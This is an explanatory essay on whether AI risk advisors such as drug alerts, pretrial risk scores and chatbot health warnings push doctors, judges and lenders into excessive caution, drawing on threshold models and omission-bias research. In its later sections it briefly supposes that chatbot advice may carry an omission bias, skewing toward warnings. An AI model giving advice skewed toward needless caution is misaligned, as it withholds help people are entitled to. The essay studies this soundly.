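# Do AI risk advisors make human decision makers too cautious?

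## What risk advisors do and when caution becomes excessive

An AI risk advisor is software that shows a human decision maker the possible harms of a choice and leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such software when they prescribe drugs or read scans, judges use it when they decide whom to release before trial, and child protection workers use it when they decide which reports to investigate. Lenders use similar tools, and the public now gets similar advice from chatbots. These tools are meant to prevent harm that their users would otherwise overlook or underestimate.

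Critics worry that a doctor who reads a warning may withhold a drug that would have helped, or that a loan officer may turn down an applicant who would have repaid. Experiments and field data can show whether people refuse more often when they have an advisor. But the software is meant to make people refuse in some cases, such as when a drug is dangerous, so someone must work out how much caution is right before the data can show whether people refuse too often.

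### The main forms of advice

Regulators distinguish software that informs a decision from software that makes it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which kinds of clinical software fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. According to CITI Program, a training organisation, software outside that definition has to inform or influence a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment. Risk advisors in and outside medicine fit that description, although some put much more pressure on the user than others.

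The simplest risk advisors produce a numerical score. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the guidance, cites software that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic details. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied a tool used in criminal courts, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It uses six-level scales to grade an arrested person's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime.

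An explicit recommendation names a choice. In Dane County, a fixed formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The judge can disagree. In the data of Ben-Michael and colleagues, a judge who was given the recommendation departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

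An interruptive alert appears in the middle of a task. For example, when a doctor orders the blood thinner warfarin for a patient already taking an antibiotic that interacts with it, a warning opens over the order form. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that clinicians ignore many such warnings, especially those that seem clinically trivial. Part of the reason is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less as warnings become more frequent or less relevant.

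A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order until the user takes an extra step or gets permission. The AHRQ summary describes a trial of a near-hard stop for warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert changed far more orders than standard practice did. According to Penn Medicine, the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received a needed drug late, though none were harmed.

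Finally, some risk advice comes as written warnings, which chatbots now give in great numbers. For example, someone asks whether to take ibuprofen before a long run, and the reply includes a paragraph on stomach bleeding and kidney strain. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. The company opened a dedicated health service to adults in the United States in July 2026.

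When an advisor gives only a risk score, the user decides how much risk is too much. A recommendation or a hard stop relies on a threshold already built into the system, which the user may or may not be able to see.

### The decision threshold

Suppose that a person can act or leave things as they are. Acting brings a benefit *B* if no harm follows and a loss *H* if harm does follow, and leaving things as they are counts as zero. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected value of acting is

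(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*.

This is above zero, and acting is worthwhile, as long as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is no longer worth it. It rises with the size of the benefit and falls with the size of the harm.

Suppose a loan does 1 unit of good, to borrower and lender together, if the borrower repays, and 9 units of damage if the borrower defaults. A loan officer who lends whenever the risk of default is below a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, does as much good as anyone can with that information. If something makes the officer count the damage as 18 units while the real damage stays at 9, the officer's threshold drops to 1/(1 + 18), or about 5.3%.

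| Probability of default | True expected value of lending | Value with the harm counted double | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.70 | +0.43 | Lends, rightly |
| 7% | +0.30 | −0.33 | Refuses, wrongly |
| 12% | −0.20 | −1.28 | Refuses, rightly |

The extra weight changes the decision only for applicants whose risk of default is between 5.3% and 10%, whom the officer refuses out of excessive caution. If a hundred applicants each carry a 7% risk, about 93 will repay and 7 will default, so lending to all of them yields 93 − (7 × 9) = 30 units of good. Refusing all of them yields nothing, but it prevents about seven defaults, so the policy looks prudent to anyone who counts only defaults.

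The idea comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) divides a doctor's options by the probability of disease: withhold treatment when it is low, test when it is intermediate, and treat when it is high. *The threshold model revisited* describes the underlying comparison between the expected utility of treating and that of not treating. The medical version reverses the formula above because it uses the probability of disease, the case in which treatment does good. Treatment is therefore worthwhile *above* a threshold of *H*/(*B* + *H*).

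People can disagree about *B* and *H* without either side making a mistake. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a prostate biopsy. A doctor who orders a biopsy once the risk of high-grade cancer passes 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with young children might reasonably want the biopsy at a lower risk, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures might hold out for a higher one. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand more than a 20% risk before accepting a prostate biopsy, while a threshold of 2% or 3% might be plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. The right threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. In another of their examples, a preventive drug carries a 1% risk of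 a side effect as bad as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. The drug is worth taking from a 10% risk of heart attack upwards if it cuts that risk by a tenth, and from 5% upwards if it cuts the risk by a fifth.

*Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) raises a harder objection, that caution which looks excessive under one theory of rationality may be sensible under another. It cites an estimate that treating suspected tuberculosis does about 36 times as much good when the patient has the disease as it does harm when the patient does not. On that estimate, treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + 36), or 2.7%. Following this threshold would mean treating many people who do not have tuberculosis, which Djulbegovic and colleagues find hard to call rational. When the researchers behind the estimate took regret into account,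 the threshold rose to between 20% and 60%.

The objection is partly right, because the figure of 36 covers only illness and death. Including the cost of the drugs would raise the threshold. The doctor's own regret does not belong in the calculation, because it is not a harm to the patient. If a patient has a 10% chance of tuberculosis, the estimate above gives treatment an expected benefit of 3.6 and an expected harm of 0.9. A doctor who waits for a 20% chance because a needless prescription would feel worse than a missed case is protecting themselves rather than the patient. The rest of the discussion therefore uses *B* and *H* only for benefits and harms to the people the decision affects. It treats the decision maker's feelings and legal exposure as possible reasons to depart from the threshold.

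### Perceived risk and risk weight

An advisor can change a decision by altering either perceived risk, which is how likely the decision maker thinks harm is, or risk weight, which is how strongly a given perceived risk counts against acting. The distinction comes from *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), which models a decision as two stages. An official first predicts how likely a bad outcome is, then balances that prediction against everything else at stake, such as a defendant's liberty or a poor household's need for a loan.

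Advocates of risk scores generally assume that the software affects only officials' predictions of risk. If so, a more accurate score should lead to better-informed decisions. But if the score also changes how officials weigh risk against other considerations, their decisions may get worse even as their predictions improve. Green and Chen regard such a change as a shift in public policy that no one has debated or voted on.

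Choices by themselves cannot reveal which route an advisor has taken. Write *w* for the risk weight, with *w* = 1 when the person counts the harm at its proper size and *w* = 2 when they count it double. The person acts when

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *w* < *B*/*H*,

where *p* is now the probability that they believe in. The perceived odds and the weight enter as a product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. A loan officer who correctly puts an applicant's risk at 7% but counts a default double will refuse. So will an officer who counts a default properly but has come to believe that the risk is about 13%, which is twice the odds. The remedies differ, however: one officer needs a better estimate and the other already has it.

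Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 83 law students sentenced defendants in a simulation. A risk score led to longer sentences for a high-risk defendant and shorter ones for a low-risk defendant. In a similar study of 340 judges, the score made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a better-off one. Either result could mean that the score led people to give risk more weight, or only that it changed how risky each defendant seemed. Researchers have to measure what people believe about the risk, as well as what they decide, to tell these explanations apart. Green and Chen did this in their own experiment on bail and loans.

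Refusals can also rise because decisions have improved. Suppose the loan officer thinks an applicant's risk is 5% when it is really 15%, and the software corrects the error. The officer then rightly refuses the loan. An advisor can also correct errors in both directions at once. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child protection tool, includes a model in which workers see a noisy signal of the danger to a child and the tool reduces the noise. Workers then less often underestimate serious danger or overestimate minor danger, so the total number of investigations could go up, go down or stay the same.

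Telling good caution from bad requires a comparison with the threshold, which much of the research does not permit. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can attribute poor performance to bias only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. That information must include how the researchers score each outcome, which here means *B* and *H*. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. Without a well-defined problem, participants guess at the goal, and a person who seems too cautious may only have guessed that errors would be penalized heavily.

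Hullman and colleagues also warn against judging a choice by its outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a good forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Similarly, one refused borrower who would have repaid does not show that the loan officer was wrong to refuse. Outside the laboratory, researchers often cannot even learn how the other choice would have turned out. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that when a judge imposes cash bail, no one observes what the defendant would have done if released without it. Many mistakes of caution therefore go unrecorded, unlike mistakes of leniency, which show up as new arrests and missed hearings.

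### Inaction, avoiding harm and avoiding blame

So far the cautious choice has been to hold back, but it can also be to intervene. Holding back is often the cautious choice with drugs and loans, while in child protection it is usually to investigate, and in a bail hearing it may be to detain. The formula still works if "acting" stands for whichever option risks the harm the advisor reports, even when that option is to do nothing.

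When software marks a small nodule on a chest scan, the radiologist can dismiss it or call the patient back for further scans, and here caution means doing more. In *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024) reviewed eleven studies of such software in lung cancer screening. People reading scans with the software's help generally found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Geppert and colleagues estimate that, if 0.5% of those screened have cancer, using the software would lead to 150 to 750 more detected cancers per million people screened, and to unnecessary surveillance for 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer.

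The figures imply that between about 0.2% and 1.2% of the people whom readers would flag only with the software's help have cancer. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as needless surveillance, dismissing a nodule is acceptable only when the risk of cancer is below about 1%. The additional surveillance is then just worthwhile at the top of the range and clearly excessive at the bottom. The estimate is not firm enough to settle whether it is excessive, since all eleven studies were at high risk of bias. More recently, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) also found that assisted readers detected more nodules and that false alarms rose in four of the five studies that reported them, but it describes these findings as exploratory.

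The radiologist may also consider a third question, which is what will happen if the nodule turns out to be cancer and the record shows that the software marked it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when they heard nothing about AI, and nearly three quarters did when AI had detected the bleed. Participants were responding to short descriptions, and a real trial would be longer and more contested. Still, a radiologist who expected such a reaction would have a reason to order another scan even when confident that the patient did not need it. This would be a defensive decision, made to protect the decision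 maker from blame and not because it is best for the person affected.

In the scan example, avoiding blame and avoiding cancer both lead to more scans, so the two motives are easy to confuse. They lead to different choices when the follow-up is itself dangerous, as with a biopsy that the patient is unlikely to need. A third motive, a general reluctance to intervene, would lead a radiologist to leave the nodule alone, against the advice of both the software and the lawyers.

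### The argument for excessive caution

The worry about risk advisors draws on several claims about people and software, which are easier to test once they stand apart:

1. People count harm that they cause above equal or greater harm that they allow.
2. A harm on display gains more weight than it deserves.
3. A recorded warning makes overriding it costly for the person who overrides it.
4. Users heed warnings.
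5. Advisors show the harms of acting more fully than the harms of not acting.

Therefore, risk advisors make human decision makers excessively cautious.

Psychologists call the tendency in the first premise omission bias. People show it with or without software, so it supports the conclusion only if an advisor triggers it, for instance by reminding a doctor that the prescription could cause a death. The second premise concerns salience, or how much a consideration stands out, regardless of how much it should count. Green and Chen report that more than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have raised this concern about pretrial scores, warning that the emphasis on risk will lead judges to treat defendants more harshly. The premise about recorded warnings concerns blame and requires no error of judgment, since a doctor who knows where the threshold lies could still have personal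 reasons to be more cautious than it requires.

Everything then depends on whether users heed the warnings. An alert that doctors dismiss unread cannot make them overcautious, however one-sided it is.

The last premise is about the content of advice. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) discusses the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should avoid steps that create a risk of harm. He argues that strong forms of the principle forbid both action and inaction, because both carry risks, and that it seems to offer guidance only when people "focus on a narrow subset of what is at stake." A drug alert has this narrow focus if it lists the dangers of a prescription but omits the danger of an untreated infection. If the omission leads a doctor to put the benefit of acting at half its true size, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 10% to 5.3%, the same drop as when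 the harm counts double.

The premises can favour different decisions. For a drug or a loan, reluctance to cause harm and a prominent warning both favour holding back. For the nodule on the scan, the warning favours more investigation, while reluctance to cause harm may favour less. So evidence that people prefer inaction is not always evidence that an advisor will make them too cautious, and in some settings it may be evidence against it.

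The argument also relies on an unstated sixth premise, that people start at or below the right threshold. A doctor who has become casual about bleeding might give it half the weight it deserves, and would then prescribe at any bleeding risk up to about 18%, when the right limit is 10%. A warning that doubled that weight would bring the doctor's limit down to 10%, and would prevent only prescriptions that the doctor should not have written.

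## Omission bias: harm from acting and harm from not acting

Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, define omission bias, the tendency behind the first premise, as preferring harm from an omission to equal or lesser harm from an act. An omission here is when someone could act but decides not to.

Suppose an infection gives a patient a 20% chance of permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. A doctor who decides against the procedure to avoid causing the damage themselves shows omission bias, and leaves the patient with the higher risk.

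### Status quo bias, loss aversion and moral rules

Status quo bias, an attachment to the current state of affairs, usually leads to the same choice as omission bias because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. When a prescription will lapse unless the doctor renews it, however, status quo bias favours renewing it and omission bias favours letting it lapse. Baron and Ritov tested this kind of conflict in an earlier experiment, described in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994). When keeping the status quo required action, participants preferred to give it up. When both options led to something new, they still leaned towards the one that required no action. The 1994 paper's own experiments also found a separate pull towards the status quo, so both tendencies seem to exist.

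Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Someone who sees deaths from a vaccine as a loss and the deaths it prevents as a gain might refuse the vaccine even if they don't care about the difference between acts and omissions. Baron and Ritov cite some evidence that fits this account. Reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when researchers told participants that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. But loss aversion cannot explain why some people accept no vaccine risk, unless they give the gain no weight.

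A person may also follow a moral rule against doing harm. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, observe that most experiments on moral dilemmas make the participant cause harm directly to do the most good, for instance by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Someone who refuses to push may be following a rule against killing or may simply prefer inaction. But if a doctor has entered a dangerous order by mistake, the rule requires the doctor to cancel it, while a preference for inaction favours leaving it.

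### The vaccination experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. The possible rates in this procedure run from 0 to 10 per 10,000 (*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall of vaccine-related information*, 2020).

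A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 per 10,000, the death rate from the disease. According to Baron and Ritov's 1994 summary, most participants gave answers well below 9. These reluctant participants tolerated about 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

In the earlier formula, a parent who stops at 5 has a risk weight of about 2, because they count one vaccine death as about two flu deaths. If every parent refused a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, an extra 4 children in every 10,000 would die. The parents who accept no risk would turn down even a vaccine a thousand times safer than the disease, and no finite weight describes them.

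Ritov and Baron also tried a version in which the vaccine was dangerous only to children in a "risk group", and no test could show who belonged to it. The overall death rate was the same as before, so this information should have made no difference, yet participants became more reluctant to vaccinate. A risk group for death from the disease had no such effect. Some drug warnings similarly mention a vulnerable minority without giving the doctor any way to tell whether the patient is in it.

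In *Outcome knowledge, regret, and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), participants tolerated less vaccine risk when they expected to learn how their decision turned out.

Because the researchers stated the probabilities, these results seem to reflect the weight people give a risk, not their perception of its size, provided that participants believed the figures. *Flu Math*, a *Scientific American* commentary on a similar experiment, argues that people may refuse because they suspect the authorities of favouring action, if only to justify their own existence. Someone who doubts an official figure may be wrong about the risk, but that doubt is not omission bias. However, *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* reports what its title states, which is some reason to think that the bias, where it occurs, changes the weight people give a risk.

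### Judgments of other people

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) tested whether the same asymmetry appears in moral judgments. In one story, an amateur tennis player is due to play a professional who is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner the night before, the amateur either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as more immoral. In another story, a witness either lies to the police about a car accident or silently lets them blame the wrong driver. In that case, 39 students (68%) judged silence less harshly than lying, and none judged it more harshly.

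Many students explained their ratings by saying that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke. To check whether they were also inferring a worse motive, the researchers wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it unprompted. Of the 33 participants who considered John's intentions the same in both cases, 10 still rated the recommendation worse and none rated it better. The drop from 65% to 30% may have several causes, since the new version also left out the outcome and asked the question differently.

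In another experiment, closer to the position of someone using a risk advisor, Spranca and colleagues asked 48 participants to rate each option in the brain damage case described above as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official. When treatment was the safer option, participants still favoured doing nothing in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%). When doing nothing was safer, they favoured treatment in only 3 of 144 (2%). The errors leaned towards inaction, but they were uncommon. In the doctor's role, participants gave the safer treatment an average rating of +53 on a scale from −100 to 100, and gave inaction −38. One participant who preferred inaction despite its higher risk explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred", but worry about blame is a separate premise of the argument.

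Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the stories about John and the witness with 313 Americans recruited online, after registering their methods and predictions. The 1991 participants had read the different endings side by side, which critics thought might have produced the effect by inviting comparison. Jamison and colleagues showed each person only one ending per story. Participants still rated the harmful act as more immoral than the harmful omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act.

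Researchers had often explained omission bias by supposing that people regret harmful acts more than harmful omissions. The replication did not support this prediction, as participants expected slightly more regret from the person who had kept silent. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have been thinking of a schemer's regret at not having done more to win. If so, the result has little bearing on a well-meaning doctor.

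*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 49 results from 21 samples. The average omission bias was *g* = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.45 means that about 67% of people judging a harmful act rate it as worse than the average person rates the matching omission. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. At the ends of the confidence interval, the figure would be about 56% and 78%, so the true effect could be anything from slight to large.

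The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, which are what the argument about risk advisors concerns. A person may think worse of someone who causes harm than of someone who allows it, and still choose the safer treatment for a patient, as most of Spranca's participants did. Yeung and colleagues also found some signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published, though an effect remained after most of their corrections for it. The average of 0.45 is therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how much omission bias changes people's choices.

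### The dispute over vaccination decisions

In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision* (2003), Connolly and Reb argued that the vaccination experiments had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose whether to vaccinate. When the vaccine and the disease were equally risky, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate, whereas people with omission bias would be expected to refuse.

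Connolly and Reb blamed the earlier results partly on the way researchers had measured preferences. As Jamison and colleagues summarise the criticism, people find it harder to balance one small probability against another than to say whether they would vaccinate, and their answers are less reliable. The scale in the original experiment adds to the problem because the best answer is at the top, so careless mistakes can only make people look reluctant. Someone who picked numbers between 0 and 10 at random would average 5, about the same as Ritov and Baron's reluctant participants.

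As an alternative explanation, Connolly and Reb suggested that their participants chose whichever option they expected to regret less if things went badly, which for some meant vaccinating. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. Interviews with parents in *Making sense of perceptions of risk of diseases and vaccinations* (2011) are consistent with this. The interviewer asked whether it would be worse for a child to die from a vaccine or from a disease the vaccine could have prevented. Most parents, including those who had not immunised their children, identified more with the view that death from the disease would be worse.

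Baron and Ritov replied in 2004, defending omission bias with a literature review and new data. Evidence about real behaviour can also support their defence. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and 103 replied. Parents who had not vaccinated their children were more likely to show omission bias on a hypothetical question, even after the researchers accounted for how dangerous each parent believed the vaccine to be. *Nudging Immunity* (2019) describes a similar result for flu, in which adults who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical case were less likely to take up a free vaccination.

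Careless answers should not predict real vaccination, so these correlations are hard to explain as noise. Causation may still run in the other direction, since a parent who has already refused a vaccine has a reason to answer the hypothetical question in a way that matches that decision. Magazine readers who follow a vaccine controversy are also an unusual group.

In a larger experiment, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues avoided the numerical scale by giving about 2,400 people a choice between a 10% chance of dying in a flu epidemic and a 5% chance of dying from a vaccine, according to *Scientific American*. Patient Care Online's *Making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices* reports that only 48% would take the vaccine themselves, although it halved their risk of death, while 57% would choose it for their child. When participants imagined being a doctor or the medical director of a health organisation,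 between 63% and 73% chose the vaccine.

Some of those who refused may have doubted the stated risks, as *Flu Math* suggests. But everyone was given the same risks, so doubt could explain the difference between roles only if it varied with the role. A sizeable minority of people, and about half in some settings, will probably accept more danger to avoid causing harm. Connolly and Reb's results are good evidence that this is not a general human preference.

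### Doctors

Most of this research used students or members of the public, but many users of risk advisors are professionals. Aberegg and colleagues (2005), in *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, sent short case descriptions to 500 American lung specialists, of whom 125 replied. Each doctor received one of two versions of each case. In one version, the doctor could choose a worse course of care by leaving things as they were, while in the other, choosing the same course required a change.

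In a case about a suspected blood clot in the lung, 71% of doctors chose the worse course when it meant doing nothing, compared with 53% when it required action. In a case of septic shock, the figures were 50% and 29%. A third case, about tube feeding, showed no clear difference. The experiment changed inaction and the status quo together, so either omission bias or status quo bias could explain the results. The size of the effect is uncertain because only a quarter of the doctors replied and one of the two positive results was barely statistically significant. Many doctors also chose the worse course when it required action, so other errors also contributed.

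Heart attack patients with kidney disease are less likely than others to receive protective drugs and procedures. In *How are treatment decisions for myocardial infarction made*, Scott, Selman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 British hospital doctors about how they treat such patients. Several worried more about harming a patient through treatment than about the harm from leaving a patient untreated, and many described complications of treatment as their own fault. Doctors who were not kidney specialists found it especially hard to accept that they might cause a patient to need dialysis.

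The doctors tended to focus on the risks of treatment when they discussed their own decisions, but more often criticised delays and failures to treat when they discussed their colleagues' decisions. They seem to have recognised the harm that not treating can do, but given it less attention when the choice was theirs.

The interviews cannot show that the doctors were too cautious, because most large trials of heart attack treatment have excluded people with kidney disease and no one knows the right threshold for them. Cardiologists at two of the four hospital trusts were also reluctant to prescribe drugs that can damage the kidneys because patients could not get appointments to have their kidney function checked. Poor follow-up makes treatment more harmful, so a lower threshold is correct in those cases.

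The evidence is even thinner in emergency medicine. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a review of research on care before patients reach hospital, found three articles that reported on omission bias. One was a report of a single case, in which doctors reflected that they had worried more about bleeding from a blood thinner than about a clot spreading to a 15-year-old patient's lungs.

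### When people prefer to act

Some people have the opposite tendency, which psychologists call action bias or commission bias. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* (2024), a paper on how to teach prescribing, gives the example of a trainee doctor who treats a patient for a kidney infection when the evidence points to a simpler urinary infection. The trainee worries more about missing something serious than about the harm antibiotics can do. This trainee is overcautious in the sense used here, but the caution leads to more treatment.

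Omission bias seems to depend on which outcome people have in mind. In one of Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments, 62 students compared two investors who ended the year with identical results. One had switched shares and the other had kept them. When the result was the worse of the two possible, 68% of the students thought the investor who had kept the shares would feel better about it. When it was the better result, between 55% and 58% thought the investor who had switched would feel better, although that lead was small enough to be due to chance. Acting seems to intensify regret after a bad result, and perhaps satisfaction after a good one. A warning draws attention to bad results of acting, and having those results in mind favours inaction.

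Being responsible for others may make people more willing to act. In Zikmund-Fisher's experiment, people chose the vaccine more often for a child or a patient than for themselves. But the participants were members of the public imagining a professional role, and Scott's doctors, who had real patients, often held back.

Baron and Ritov (2004) discuss other psychologists' suggestion that some apparent omission bias is a preference for whatever is normal. On a ward where nearly every patient with a fever gets antibiotics, this preference would lead a doctor to prescribe them. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that omission bias depends on a person's role and on whether they are choosing for themselves or for others, but they had too few studies to be confident.

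An alert about a possible missed infection may reach a doctor who already tends to treat too much, and omission bias would then help offset that tendency.

### Whether the asymmetry is a mistake

The word "bias" implies an error, but not everyone accepts that omission bias is one. Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their own goals, including their goals for others. By this definition, someone can be biased and still stand by their choice after thinking it over. *Nudging Immunity* also calls the tendency a bias, but allows that it may survive careful reflection and is not necessarily irrational.

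Spranca and colleagues accept that there are usually good reasons to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. People often fail to help because they do not know that help is needed, while harmful acts tend to involve more effort and worse motives. The researchers think people learn a sensible rule from these ordinary cases and then apply it where the reasons for it are absent. They cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that without those reasons, the remaining difference between acting and not acting is morally trivial. For example, John has only a few ways of recommending the dressing and countless ways of not warning his opponent, but the number of ways to cause an illness has no bearing on whether causing it is wrong.

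There may also be a practical reason to punish acts more than omissions. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, give the example of litter on a beach. One person dropped it and everyone nearby failed to pick it up, so punishing the litterer takes less effort than punishing everyone else. They tested the idea with 580 people in a game played for real money, in which some players could take money from a victim and others could pay to restore it. Players still punished harmful acts more than harmful omissions when fewer people had failed to help than had done the harm, though many thought it equally fair to punish both. Saving effort could justify a general habit of blaming acts more, but it gives a doctor no reason to leave a patient at greater risk, because only one doctor is involved and either choice is easy to trace.

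Many philosophers hold that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, even when the intentions and results are the same. They argue that people have a strong claim not to be harmed for someone else's benefit, and a weaker claim to be rescued. If the claims were equally strong, a surgeon could justifiably kill one healthy person to save five with the organs, and failing to give to famine relief would be as wrong as poisoning someone. Spranca and colleagues reply that intuitions about such cases may themselves be products of bias. They add that in some cases acting and not acting differ in other relevant ways. For example, a person might refuse to shoot one prisoner, even if doing so would stop a dictator from shooting ten, because giving in would encourage more such threats.

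That reply does not resolve the surgeon example. The claim against being harmed for others is serious, but it applies only when the harm and the benefit fall on different people. In the vaccine experiment, the same child faces both risks, and before anyone knows how the child will react, the vaccine makes death less likely. A parent who refuses it at 5 deaths per 10,000 is not protecting the child from being harmed for someone else's benefit. With most prescriptions, too, the same patient bears the risk and gets the benefit. A patient may decline a treatment for any reason, but a doctor who withholds it without asking cannot appeal to that right. In these cases omission bias is a mistake, and the caution it produces is excessive.

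Bail is different, because detention harms the defendant in order to protect other people. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should therefore require a *higher* risk of new crime before detaining anyone. If judges share that view, it would counteract the harshness that critics expect pretrial risk scores to cause.

Anyone who thinks that harm from acting deserves extra weight can include that weight in the decision threshold. In the earlier loan example, counting the harm at one and a half times its size lowers the threshold from 10% to 1/(1 + 13.5), or about 6.9%. A decision maker who refuses at a risk of 8% is too cautious under the 10% threshold but not under the 6.9% one. Using an AI advisor does not change the right amount of extra weight, if there is any. If the advisor's warning lowers the decision maker's limit from 6.9% to 5%, the additional refusals are excessive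 under both thresholds.

The classic experiments can't show how a warning affects omission bias, because none of them included an advisor. Participants read the risks of acting and of not acting in the same question, whereas a drug alert may mention only the danger of the drug. A warning might strengthen omission bias by reminding doctors that any harm from the drug would be their doing, and a chatbot's advice might have an omission bias of its own. A recommendation to treat could weaken the bias by making doctors feel that they share the responsibility. The doctors in Scott's study said that consulting colleagues eased the burden of a possible bad outcome and made risky treatment easier to choose, and some doctors may come to feel the same way about consulting software.

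## Vivid warnings and the weight people give to a risk

Omission bias occurs even without software, but the second premise concerns an effect of the warning itself. It holds that displaying a harm leads people to give it more weight than it deserves. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades on advertisements and health messages.

### Vividness, salience and information

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) uses the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross's definition of vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete, easy to picture and close to the reader in time or space. For example, a photograph of a patient vomiting blood is a vivid warning, whereas the sentence "This drug may cause gastrointestinal haemorrhage" is a pallid one.

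Vividness is only one source of salience. A vivid picture usually makes a harm stand out, but so does a red border or a pop-up over an order form, even if the warning's wording is dull.

A vivid warning may also contain new information. If a doctor learns from the photograph that the bleeding is worse than they had assumed, they had underestimated *H* and should prescribe less often. The premise therefore needs evidence from comparisons in which both versions contain the same facts, or in which the vivid material is irrelevant to the decision.

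Vividness can affect a decision in several ways, even when the facts stay the same. It can raise perceived risk. People who have watched a house burn down probably think fires are more likely than people who have read about one in the local paper, an example Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, takes from earlier research. Vividness can also change risk weight, if a frightening image makes people care less about how likely the harm is. Sunstein admits that the two effects are often hard to tell apart in practice.

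A warning can also lower people's opinion of the benefit. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication of an experiment from 2000, found that people who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial. The usual explanation is that the risks make people feel worse about the technology as a whole. Similarly, a doctor who reads an alert about bleeding may come to think that the drug works less well, even though the alert contained no information about its effectiveness. This would lower the doctor's threshold in the same way as an alert that leaves out the benefits.

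### Vivid messages and persuasion

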